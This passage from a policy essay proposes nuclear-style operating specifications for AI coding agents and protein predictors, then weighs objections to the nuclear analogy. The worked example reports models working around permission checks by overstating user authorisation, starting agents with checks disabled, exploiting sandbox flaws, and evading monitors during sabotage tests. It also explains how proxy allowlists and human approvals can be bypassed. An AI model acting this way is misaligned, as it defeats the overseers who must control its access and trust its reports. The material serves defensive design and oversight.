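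A backup can't undo the harm if the agent emails a customer the wrong dose of a medicine and the customer takes it. The last chance to prevent that harm may be before the email is sent, when the monitor would have to check whether the advice is correct. That check requires medical knowledge, unlike consulting a terrain map or counting deletions.

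## A worked example: an operating specification for an AI coding agent

Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of an AI agent to edit its code. Each copy works in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that holds one project. It reads and edits the code, runs tests and proposes a change, and a person decides whether to merge that change into the main code. The table illustrates an operating specification for these agents in the nuclear format. Its numbers are invented, and a real specification would need a safety analysis behind every row.

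"Now" in the last column means existing tools can enforce the entry and staff can check it by trying to break it. "Layer only" means the entry holds only while every relevant action passes through the permission layer. "Blank" means present methods cannot supply what the row requires.

| Part | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | An outage of the company's service, or the loss or theft of customer data. Accepted frequency: blank | Blank |
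| Safety limit on access | No agent can write to a production system (one that serves customers) or merge its own changes | Now |
| Safety limit on code | No proposed change contains a deliberately hidden flaw. Accepted rate: blank | Blank |
| Trip setting | An agent halts if it tries to connect to any address outside an approved list | Layer only |
| LCO | No agent runs unless its sandbox is working and a log that agents cannot edit is recording its actions | Now |
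| Required action and completion time | If the log fails, each agent halts after at most 10 unlogged actions, and staff review those before it restarts. If an agent may have caused the failure, staff cut off its access at once | Layer only |
| Surveillance requirement | Before each task, a program on the agent's machine tries a forbidden connection and a forbidden write. A spare machine with the same settings repeats the test every 10 seconds | Now |
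| Change control | A new model version, tool or set of instructions needs fresh tests and approval before use | Layer only |

### Keeping agents out of production

The agents cannot write to production because they have no password for it and their machines have no network route to it. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leave it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. A sandbox restricts which files and networks a program can reach. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way when it runs on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, passwords and other secrets are available during setup, but the system removes them before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

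An agent still needs a credential to submit its proposals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give the agent's commands a placeholder and insert the real credential into requests to an approved address. The agent can then use the credential but not copy it. The credential should permit only the submission of proposals.

Many default settings are looser than this. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, not the tools that read files and fetch web pages. A sandboxed command can also read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords, unless someone blocks them. On a separate page, Anthropic warns that the sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. The specification therefore puts the whole agent program inside a virtual machine.

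Virtual machines have flaws too. Forkast, a news site, describes one that let a program escape from the virtual machine behind another Anthropic product, and attributes most such weaknesses to the custom code that connects an agent to its surroundings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have been able to reach. The computer that hosts the virtual machines should therefore hold no production passwords either. An agent that escaped could then steal the company's code but would have no direct way into the customer database.

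### The two blanks

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Limits on access reduce the potential damage. To set an accepted frequency of failure, the company would also need to know how often the reviewer merges harmful code proposed by an agent, because merged code reaches production.

The closest published evidence is from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This comparison shows which model did better, but not how often either one does harm. By the 3/p rule, even 54,000 tasks with no flags would show only that the rate of harm is below about one in 18,000. If each of the 1,000 agents did ten tasks a day, that rate would still allow a harmful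 change about every other day.

A flag also depends on a monitor detecting something. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra puts less incriminating information in its written reasoning than its predecessor did, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

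The rate is even harder to estimate when the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during its behavioural audit and judged that, in 43% of transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the measured rate for this effect.

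### Halting on a forbidden connection

Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that checks each address against a list. By default, an unlisted address needs approval from the user or a second AI model, but a strict setting blocks it outright. OpenAI (2026) sets similar rules for its staff's use of Codex. The agent may connect to expected addresses, needs approval for unfamiliar ones, and may not connect to pastebin.com, a text-sharing site.

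Refusing a connection does not stop the agent. Claude Code tells the model which address it blocked, and the model can try something else, so the company would have to add a program that reads the refusals and halts the agent. Claude Code's auto mode is a partial precedent. In that mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews risky actions. After repeated blocks, the system goes back to asking the user, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*.

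Halting at the first attempt would cause false trips, because ordinary programming tools often connect to their makers' servers to check for updates. If one task in 50 caused a false trip, 10,000 tasks a day would produce 200 needless halts, which would take about 17 hours of staff time at five minutes each. The company should first run its usual tools without an agent, record the addresses they contact, and either approve those addresses or disable the connections.

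The trip is marked "layer only" because the proxy checks the domain name and, by default, does not look inside encrypted traffic. If the list includes github.com, an agent could upload the company's code to a stranger's account there. A shorter list would reduce this risk, and these agents could probably manage with the company's own code server and an internal copy of the software packages they use.

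An agent may also bypass the layer. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which it started other agents with the checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

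The specification uses trips instead of requiring people to approve individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but in a test reported on the website Hyrax, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. If one action in ten needed approval, a user watching one agent at 30 actions a minute would reach 50 requests in 17 minutes.

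The classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. It is clearly the better reviewer, but Willison points out that it still misses 11%. He is more worried about attackers who hide instructions in what the agent reads. The company can use a classifier in addition to the limits, but it should not claim that a classifier gives it a hard limit.

### Completion times at machine speed

A plant may have 72 hours to repair a diesel generator. The number of actions that agents take while a safeguard is out of service is

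exposure = agents × actions per minute × minutes

At 30 actions a minute, 1,000 agents would take 1,000 × 30 × 4,320 actions in 72 hours, or about 130 million. The company can instead choose the number of actions it will accept and solve for the time:

allowed time = accepted actions / (agents × actions per minute)

| Accepted actions | One agent | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 minutes | 2 seconds |
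| 10,000 | 5.6 hours | 20 seconds |
| 1 million | 23 days | 33 minutes |

One way to choose is to use the figures for Mythos 5.1. If each monitored response counts as one action, fewer than one action in 10,000 was a workaround of the kind Anthropic found. An outage lasting 10,000 actions would include less than one such workaround on average, and an outage lasting 130 million could include up to 13,000. The true rate may be higher, because Anthropic could count only the workarounds its monitoring caught.

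The company also has to review whatever the agents did during the outage. At ten seconds per action, reviewing 10,000 actions takes 28 hours of work. Reviewing 130 million would take about 180 people working for a year.

Twenty seconds is too short for a person to respond. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra pages people who can stop the work, which is sensible for problems that need judgement. But if someone needs five minutes to answer the page, 1,000 agents take another 150,000 actions. An automatic halt can be fast enough. If software checks the log every 10 seconds and needs 5 more to stop the agents, at most 7,500 actions go unlogged.

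That figure depends on the speed of the model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly. If the agents' actions sped up by the full 2.5 times, 18,750 actions would get through in the same 15 seconds, well over the limit, even though the safeguard had not changed.

The specification therefore sets its limit in actions rather than seconds. The log confirms each record it stores, and the layer stops any agent that is 10 actions ahead of the last confirmation. With 1,000 agents, there can be at most 10,000 unconfirmed actions, however fast the agents work, provided that the layer also counts any further agents they start. The company could reduce this total to zero by requiring a confirmation before every action, but then every brief network fault would interrupt all 1,000 agents.

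A count of actions is still a rough measure of harm, because a single command can run a script that deletes thousands of files. The access limit therefore has to restrict what each action can do.

A required action like this has at least one real example. When OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards for Astra inside the company, it paused noncompliant workloads until they complied. The system card does not say how quickly OpenAI had to find and pause them.

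### Logs, tests and new versions

Claude Code has a setting, similar to an LCO, that lets an administrator make the program exit if a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting. By default, the program runs commands without the sandbox in that case. Codex can send its users' requests, approval decisions, tool results and network refusals to a separate server. The company needs this log because, as Forkast notes, isolating an agent also prevents ordinary security software from monitoring activity inside the isolated environment.

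The people who set these conditions must be the only ones who can relax them. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code says that users cannot undo an administrator's rule denying a tool access to a file. The sandbox's file rules are weaker, because a user can add an exception that lets commands read a blocked folder. An administrator can prevent this with another setting, but has to know that the setting exists.

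The specification requires a test before each task because of four incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A program that tried to load an outside web page before each run would have found the mistake in seconds. Finding the incidents afterwards was much harder. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four, and its later search covered about 481 million.

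An hourly test would not be enough, because a fault that affected every machine just after a test could last for 1.8 million actions. The spare machine would detect a shared fault within 10 seconds, or 5,000 actions, but a fault on one agent's machine could last until that agent's next task.

The test also has to run the same way the agent's own commands do. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to create a file in a forbidden folder. If the user instead types the command into Claude Code directly, it usually runs outside the sandbox, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's limits work.

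Change control is "layer only" because the layer can refuse any model whose name is not on the approved list, but the company cannot inspect what its supplier runs under that name. Each new version needs fresh tests. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next Opus model, Claude Opus 5.5, reports strong results in coding. It also reports that, in tests of agents without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models Anthropic compared. A company that upgraded for the coding scores and relied on its old safety evidence would have missed the low refusal rate.

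### The same table for a protein-structure predictor

A program like AlphaFold has one kind of input, a protein's sequence of amino acids, and one kind of output, its predicted shape. A specification for a laboratory's copy might look like this:

| Part | Entry | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | A researcher acts on a wrong structure, or someone uses a correct one to make a toxin more dangerous. Accepted frequency of the second: blank | Blank |
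| Safety limit on access | The program can read a sequence and write a structure, and has no network connection | Now |
| Safety limit on output | At least nine in ten released structures match laboratory results to within a stated error | Now |
| Trip setting | The program rejects anything except the 20 standard amino acids, up to the longest sequence tested, and withholds structures with an average confidence score below 70 out of 100 | Now |
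| LCO | Both checks are working, and the weights are identical to the approved copy | Now |
| Required action and completion time | Stop answering at once, and recompute every structure released since the last good test | Now |
| Surveillance requirement | Every day, rerun 100 known proteins. Every three months, compare predictions with newly published laboratory structures | Now |
| Change control | New weights need a new accuracy test before release | Now |

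The coding agent's table has three rows marked "now", three marked "layer only" and two left blank. The predictor's table has seven rows marked "now" and one left blank. It has no "layer only" rows because the predictor has no tools it could use to bypass its checks.

The biggest difference is in the limit on output. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape with X-rays or electron microscopes, so researchers can check each prediction against a measurement. Since 1994, a regular competition called CASP has tested predictors on structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers or train a program on them. A company has no comparable set of known answers for checking whether a code change hides a flaw.

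The accuracy figure applies only within a limited domain. It may not hold for proteins unlike any that laboratories have measured, or for those with no single stable shape. The confidence score identifies only some of these proteins.

Time also matters less. Suppose 1,000 copies of the predictor ran with a faulty check and each produced one structure a minute. They would release 4.3 million structures in 72 hours, but the laboratory could withdraw and recompute them. The harm would be limited to decisions that researchers had already made using them.

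The remaining blank concerns the misuse of correct outputs. An accurate picture of a toxin's shape would help someone alter it so that existing antibodies no longer stick to it. A vaccine researcher might submit the same sequence, so the laboratory cannot tell the purpose from the input. The laboratory could screen requests against a list of known toxins, but a sufficiently altered sequence might not match, and the screen would block some legitimate users. Anyone could also avoid the screen by running their own copy of AlphaFold 2, since its weights are public.

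After predicting the structure, an attacker would still have to make the protein and deliver it, and it is unclear how much the prediction improves the chance of success. Other narrow programs may help an attacker more. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, took software they normally used to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to search for them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The program worked as designed and stayed within its domain of inputs and outputs.

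The predictor's limits also apply only while people use it by itself. If the company gave the predictor to its coding agents as a tool, the combined system could do everything the agents can do, and the company would have to go back to the first table.

### Signs of an empty envelope

A developer can fill in every row of such a table without limiting anything. A reviewer should look for these signs:

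- Nobody measures the limit, or no result could exceed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this complaint about Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons. The scores rose and Anthropic judged that they were not high enough, but it was unclear what higher number would have been. Ask the developer which test result would have stopped the release.
- There is no required action, or the action is to "investigate". Ask who or what stops the system, and what happens if the cause is still unknown when the time runs out.
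- The completion time is in hours, with no figure for how many actions the system takes in that time. Multiply it out.
- The evidence comes from an earlier model, or from the same model with different tools. Compare the version and settings in the test report with those in service.
- The specification describes what a product can do and not how the company has set it up. Codex has a profile that OpenAI's *Permissions* calls "danger-full-access", which removes the local sandbox. OpenAI's rules for its own staff allow only two sandbox modes, one that can read files and one that can also write inside the project. Ask for the settings file, and for the names of the people who can change it.
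- A person's approval is the only safeguard for a serious harm. Ask how many dangerous requests the company has slipped in among the real ones, and how many of those the approvers caught.
- The limits do not apply during the developer's own tests. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems in a test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believes that its production safeguards would have prevented this. A specification that covered only released products would have had nothing to say about that incident.
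- Nobody has ever set off the trip on purpose. Ask the developer to disconnect the log while the reviewer watches, and count the actions that follow.
- The specification is for a general-purpose agent and has no blanks. The developer has either found a method that nobody else has published or written something in the box to fill it. Start with the row on the model's behaviour, and ask where the number came from.

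## Disputes over whether the comparison holds

Two entries in the coding agent's specification are blank because nobody knows how often such an agent causes serious harm or hides a flaw in its code. Gaps like these raise the question of whether reactors and aircraft are the right precedents for AI.

Much of the published criticism concerns nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field and started from the comparison with weapons. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, responded to proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for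 each sector. These objections are mostly about stopping a technology from spreading, whereas technical specifications govern how a licensed operator runs a machine it already has.

### Limits without a theory

A reactor engineer can calculate how fast pressure will rise after a fault, but there is no comparable theory for predicting what a large AI model will do with an unfamiliar request. Khlaaf (2023) argued in the TIME article *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* that scientists have studied nuclear catastrophe since the Manhattan Project but have no scientific basis for predicting when, if ever, artificial general intelligence will emerge.

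In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also doubt that the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated reliably. Insurers estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players calculate their odds from the cards. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

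Early nuclear regulators had little theory either. In 1950, safety advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had almost no operating experience and no way to estimate how likely an accident was. They assumed a severe one and kept the public at a distance. For a reactor producing P kilowatts of heat, their rule of thumb for that distance in miles was

R = 0.01 × √P

A modern reactor producing 3 million kilowatts of heat would need about 17 miles of separation on every side. Regulators later accepted shorter distances because designers put reactors inside containment buildings. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), an AI Now Institute report, describes how a 1973 Commission report set out defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers, before anyone had put numbers on the risk.

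Regulators also tightened limits after discovering they knew less than they had thought. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach a model core, contrary to expectations. The Atomic Energy Commission set a temporary limit of 2,300 °F on the temperature of fuel tubes in 1971 and lowered it to 2,200 °F two years later.

It is therefore reasonable to answer the physics objection by saying that ignorance calls for tighter limits, but nuclear regulators could limit a quantity that they knew was linked to potential harm. Although the advisers of 1950 did not know the probability of an accident, they knew the reactor's power, which largely determines how much radioactive material it can release. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is the amount of computing used to train it. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than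 10²⁵ calculations. Inspectors can check that number, but a later model may do more with less computing. Nobody knows how much harm a given amount of computing makes possible, so a regulator who halved the threshold could not tell how much this improved safety.

Tightening a limit to allow for uncertainty works much better for an AI system's access than for its behaviour. If a company does not know how often its agent makes bad payments, it can cut the agent's daily spending limit from $10,000 to $500, which reduces the most it can lose in a day by the same factor of 20. A model's behaviour has no such quantity to reduce, so a cautious regulator can only forbid a use or restrict what the model can reach.

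A trip setting does not need a theory that predicts failures. Nobody can reliably predict a stock market crash, but US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close before late afternoon. Regulators lowered that threshold from 10% after the Flash Crash of 2010, when prices plunged and recovered within minutes. The rule works because exchanges can measure prices continuously and a short pause does limited damage. But without a theory of crashes, nobody can calculate whether 7% is the right threshold.

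### Limits against an opponent

People can change their behavior when they know a shutdown threshold, unlike the coolant in a reactor. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading when the main index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days. Critics argued that investors were rushing to sell before the pause, and regulators suspended the rule.

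AI limits also have to hold against people trying to defeat them. In *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that guardrails are cheap to remove by fine-tuning, or further training, on dangerous material. They also see no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear technology. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but a model that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They note that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, so governments have far less control over AI than they had over the bomb. They recommend norms of behaviour and risk assessments in secure facilities, like those for research on dangerous pathogens, instead of copying nuclear controls.

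A reactor licence binds the operator of a physical plant, which others cannot copy by downloading it. Once a model's weights are public, however, anyone can fine-tune the model or run it without the original permission layer. An operating envelope can therefore bind the service a company runs, but not copies of a model it has released.

For a service, security engineers have a partial answer. Suppose each attempt to misuse a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past every safeguard. An attacker who makes 10,000 independent attempts succeeds with probability

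1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts, an attacker's chance of success falls to about 0.1% per account. An attacker who can open 1,000 accounts again has a 63% chance, so the limit on attempts also depends on checking who opens accounts.

Nuclear plants also have to plan for attackers. The NRC defines a "design basis threat", the kind of attack a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and tests the guards with mock attacks at least once every three years. Plants do not have to defend against a foreign army. An AI developer could similarly state which attackers its system's operating limits are designed to withstand, and a customer who faces stronger ones would know not to rely on those limits.

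In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) suggests modeling independent AI testing on Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail. Its ratings for safes include how many minutes a safe withstands attack with specified tools, so a buyer can choose an alarm that brings the police sooner. A developer could likewise report how many hours skilled testers needed to get past its safeguards, and show that it normally detects and stops an attack sooner. That figure would go out of date much faster than a safe's rating, because attackers can use newer AI models.

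An AI agent may itself look for a way out of its containment. Lorica reports that in September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models gained limited internet access through a mistake in the network settings. The company paused some of its training work to improve its defences, which it tests with its strongest models. These models may find gaps that people miss, but a tester that is a copy of the contained agent may overlook the same gap or conceal it.

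Security measures can also create new dangers. Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525 used one to lock the captain out.

### Learning from failures

Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because people investigated accidents. Guerra, quoted on an AI Now Institute page, says nuclear energy is safe because "we spend a lot of time learning from the things that go wrong". After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. What they learned about metal fatigue applied to every later pressurised airliner.

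A lesson about one AI model may not stay useful for as long as a lesson about one type of aircraft. The final report on the crash of Air France 447 took three years, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. A later model may not have the fault that was investigated, and it may have new ones.

Investigators of AI incidents have some advantages. They can often replay an incident many times, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5, and try several models in the same situation. Some lessons also concern ordinary equipment, such as a misconfigured network connection, which is dangerous whichever model is using it.

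Slow change also preserves mistakes. Verma and Williams (2025) note that decisions made before Fukushima was built, including the height of the seawall and the location of the diesel generators, contributed to the accident decades later. If someone notices a bad setting in an AI system, the developer can correct it across its whole service in a day.

People also do not always need a disaster to learn from. Guerra and Khlaaf recount that the 1975 reactor risk study had ranked the type of accident that happened at Three Mile Island among the most probable. A similar incident had also occurred at Davis-Besse in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the Three Mile Island crew would do 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was at only 9% power, and the crew recognised the problem in time. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox,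 urged the company to give operators clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

Khlaaf bases the case for regulating AI like nuclear energy on small failures. Safety engineers assume that minor faults can combine into a catastrophe, so regulators check everything in a nuclear plant, down to the concrete. Khlaaf gives the example of a software bug that contributed to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. Khlaaf doubts that developers who cannot prevent today's harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, could control larger ones.

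Khlaaf criticised AI companies for asking the government to license powerful future models while resisting the EU AI Act's rules for existing ones. Khlaaf also opposed a general licence for AI, because AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software and the licensing rules would reach too far. Instead, Khlaaf wanted developers to use existing nuclear-grade methods for such components in high-risk applications.

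In 2026, agents that had escaped from tests affected real organisations without causing a catastrophe, which supports treating small failures as warnings. This approach would fail if a capable agent behaved well until it had enough access to do great damage, as it might, because there would be no smaller incidents to investigate first. Requiring an accident record before setting limits would be reckless in that case, but setting limits without one brings back the problem of deciding what to measure.

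### Self-regulation and resilience

The whole industry might lose public support even after an accident that people could learn from. CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington, warned that one large AI disaster could stall innovation, much as the backlash after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed nuclear power. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj described the largest AI companies as hostages of one another. If one takes a reckless risk, the others may feel compelled to follow, and all may suffer the consequences. Bhardwaj recommends that they regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did, but still considers government regulation essential.

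US utilities have put pressure on one another to run their plants safely mainly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after Three Mile Island. It sends experienced staff to inspect members' plants and tells the owners what it finds, usually in private. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then criticised the company's management to its directors, and the top executives soon left. Pressure from other utilities was effective in that case, but it came after the regulator had closed the plant.

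Utilities could share safety information easily because most had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers. AI companies do compete, and a detailed incident report may reveal what a new model can do. Airlines are a more encouraging example, since they compete for passengers but share safety data. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that industry groups were key to improving safety in both aviation and nuclear power, and could do something similar for AI.

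Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks well enough before release. One of their examples is a hospital tool from the software company Epic, which seemed good at predicting sepsis in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are often used to treat sepsis, so the tool was partly using the answer to make its prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example through early-warning systems, incident reporting and better defences at likely targets.

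They also argue that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies and create single points of failure, because many products would depend on the same model. France's nuclear industry, which built its reactors to a few standard designs, had a similar problem. After inspectors found cracks in some pipes in late 2021, the operator had to keep about a dozen reactors shut for checks and repairs. The country's nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than 30 years.

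This is a stronger argument against licensing a few model developers than against operating limits. A hospital can set operating limits for its own agent whichever model it uses, and a rule that the agent may run only while a tested backup exists is a form of resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor also support regulating highly consequential uses, and cite the trading halts that followed the Flash Crash.

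The essay's claim that the risk lies mainly in deployment is less convincing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so evidence from released products would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### What safety rules cost

A common objection is that nuclear regulation made reactors so expensive that the US stopped building them. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this to a "regulatory ratchet". In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply about 56% of US electricity by 2000, but nuclear's share has been around 20% since the late 1980s. The post presents this history as encouraging for people who want to stop AI, since the rest of the economy kept growing, but someone who wants AI companies to prosper could see it as a warning.

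Other factors also reduced orders for US nuclear plants and raised their costs. US electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. High interest rates then made long construction projects much more expensive. Utilities had mostly stopped ordering plants before the accident at Three Mile Island. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in the journal Joule that costs such as engineering and worker supervision accounted for more than half of the rise in US plant costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

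Regulation added to the cost of nuclear plants, particularly when rules changed during construction. After Three Mile Island, utilities had to redesign and rebuild parts of unfinished plants. But the Vogtle reactors in Georgia, which cost more than twice the original estimate, also suffered from incomplete designs, faulty work and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse in 2017. In South Korea, reported construction costs fell over several decades as companies repeatedly built similar reactors, although some researchers question the figures.

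Aviation grew under strict safety rules, which is strong evidence against the idea that such rules prevent growth. Airlines carried about 300 million passengers worldwide in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, while flying became far safer. Rising incomes and more efficient jets drove much of that growth, and the US government stopped controlling fares and routes after 1978. Safety rules may still have slowed growth somewhat.

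A manufacturer can spread the cost of certifying one airliner design over thousands of aircraft, while many US utilities built reactors to individual designs. AI is closer to aviation in this respect. If a safety analysis costs $20 million and the model performs a million tasks a day for six months, the analysis adds about 11 cents to the cost of each task. A company that builds its own agent for 10,000 tasks could not afford that analysis, so it would need a standard envelope from its supplier, with a smaller check of its own settings.

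### Nuclear rules under pressure from AI

The nuclear precedent is changing, partly because of AI. Fortune (2026) links the changes to President Trump's aim of quadrupling US nuclear energy production as data centres increase demand for electricity. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify discarding long-established safety standards.

Guerra and Khlaaf trace the change in nuclear regulation to two executive orders. In February 2025, the White House gave its budget office oversight of rules written by agencies that had been independent, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In May, Executive Order 14300 required the NRC to decide on any application to build and operate a new reactor within 18 months, to review its regulations as a whole, and to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits. They object that the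 deadline applies even to designs with no safety record, and that both departments have reasons to want AI to advance quickly.

The order also criticized two principles of radiation protection. The linear no-threshold model assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe. The ALARA principle follows from this model and requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already within legal limits.

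In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed replacing ALARA while keeping the dose limits. According to the American Institute of Physics, the proposal also keeps the linear no-threshold model, despite the order's criticism of it. Under the new "graded approach", operators would have to take stricter measures as doses approached a limit. In *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, Pappas (2026) warns that people near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now.

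*NRC is (sort of) getting rid of "as low as reasonably achievable" standard* reports that the NRC expects the change to ALARA to save industry, including medicine and research, only about $9.5 million a year. The article takes this as a sign that the new rules will work much like the old ones. The difference still matters for anyone copying the nuclear model, because ALARA requires an operator to keep improving even when no limit is close. An AI envelope without such a requirement would let a developer operate right up to its limits.

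Other changes affect how the NRC gathers and checks evidence:

- In September, the NRC proposed changing how plants report events that are not emergencies, and reducing routine record-keeping. gHale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, also lists a more graded approach to earthquake design.
- In October, it finalised a rule that lets applicants use evidence from reactors demonstrated under the energy or defence departments. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.
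- In November, it announced that its independent committee of safety experts would concentrate on new designs and significant safety issues. The NRC's chairman says this puts their expertise where it matters most, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Some of these changes may be sensible. Reusing good test data avoids duplicated work, and a committee with less routine business can spend longer on an unfamiliar reactor. But the committee may miss a problem in a design everyone considers familiar, just as the NRC and the industry missed corrosion at Davis-Besse.

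Guerra and Khlaaf also oppose using language models to draft licensing documents. They argue that engineers come to understand a plant by working out why it is safe, so a generated document could look complete even if no one had done that work. Their claim that AI cannot help at all goes too far, since a model could check an engineer's analysis for mistakes. But their concern about lost understanding also applies to a developer that asks its own model to write the model's safety case.

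The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* calls on federal policymakers to reverse the commission's loss of independence. The NRC had about 50 years of practice and an established body of law when its independence came under pressure. A new AI regulator would have neither and would face the same arms-race argument from the start.
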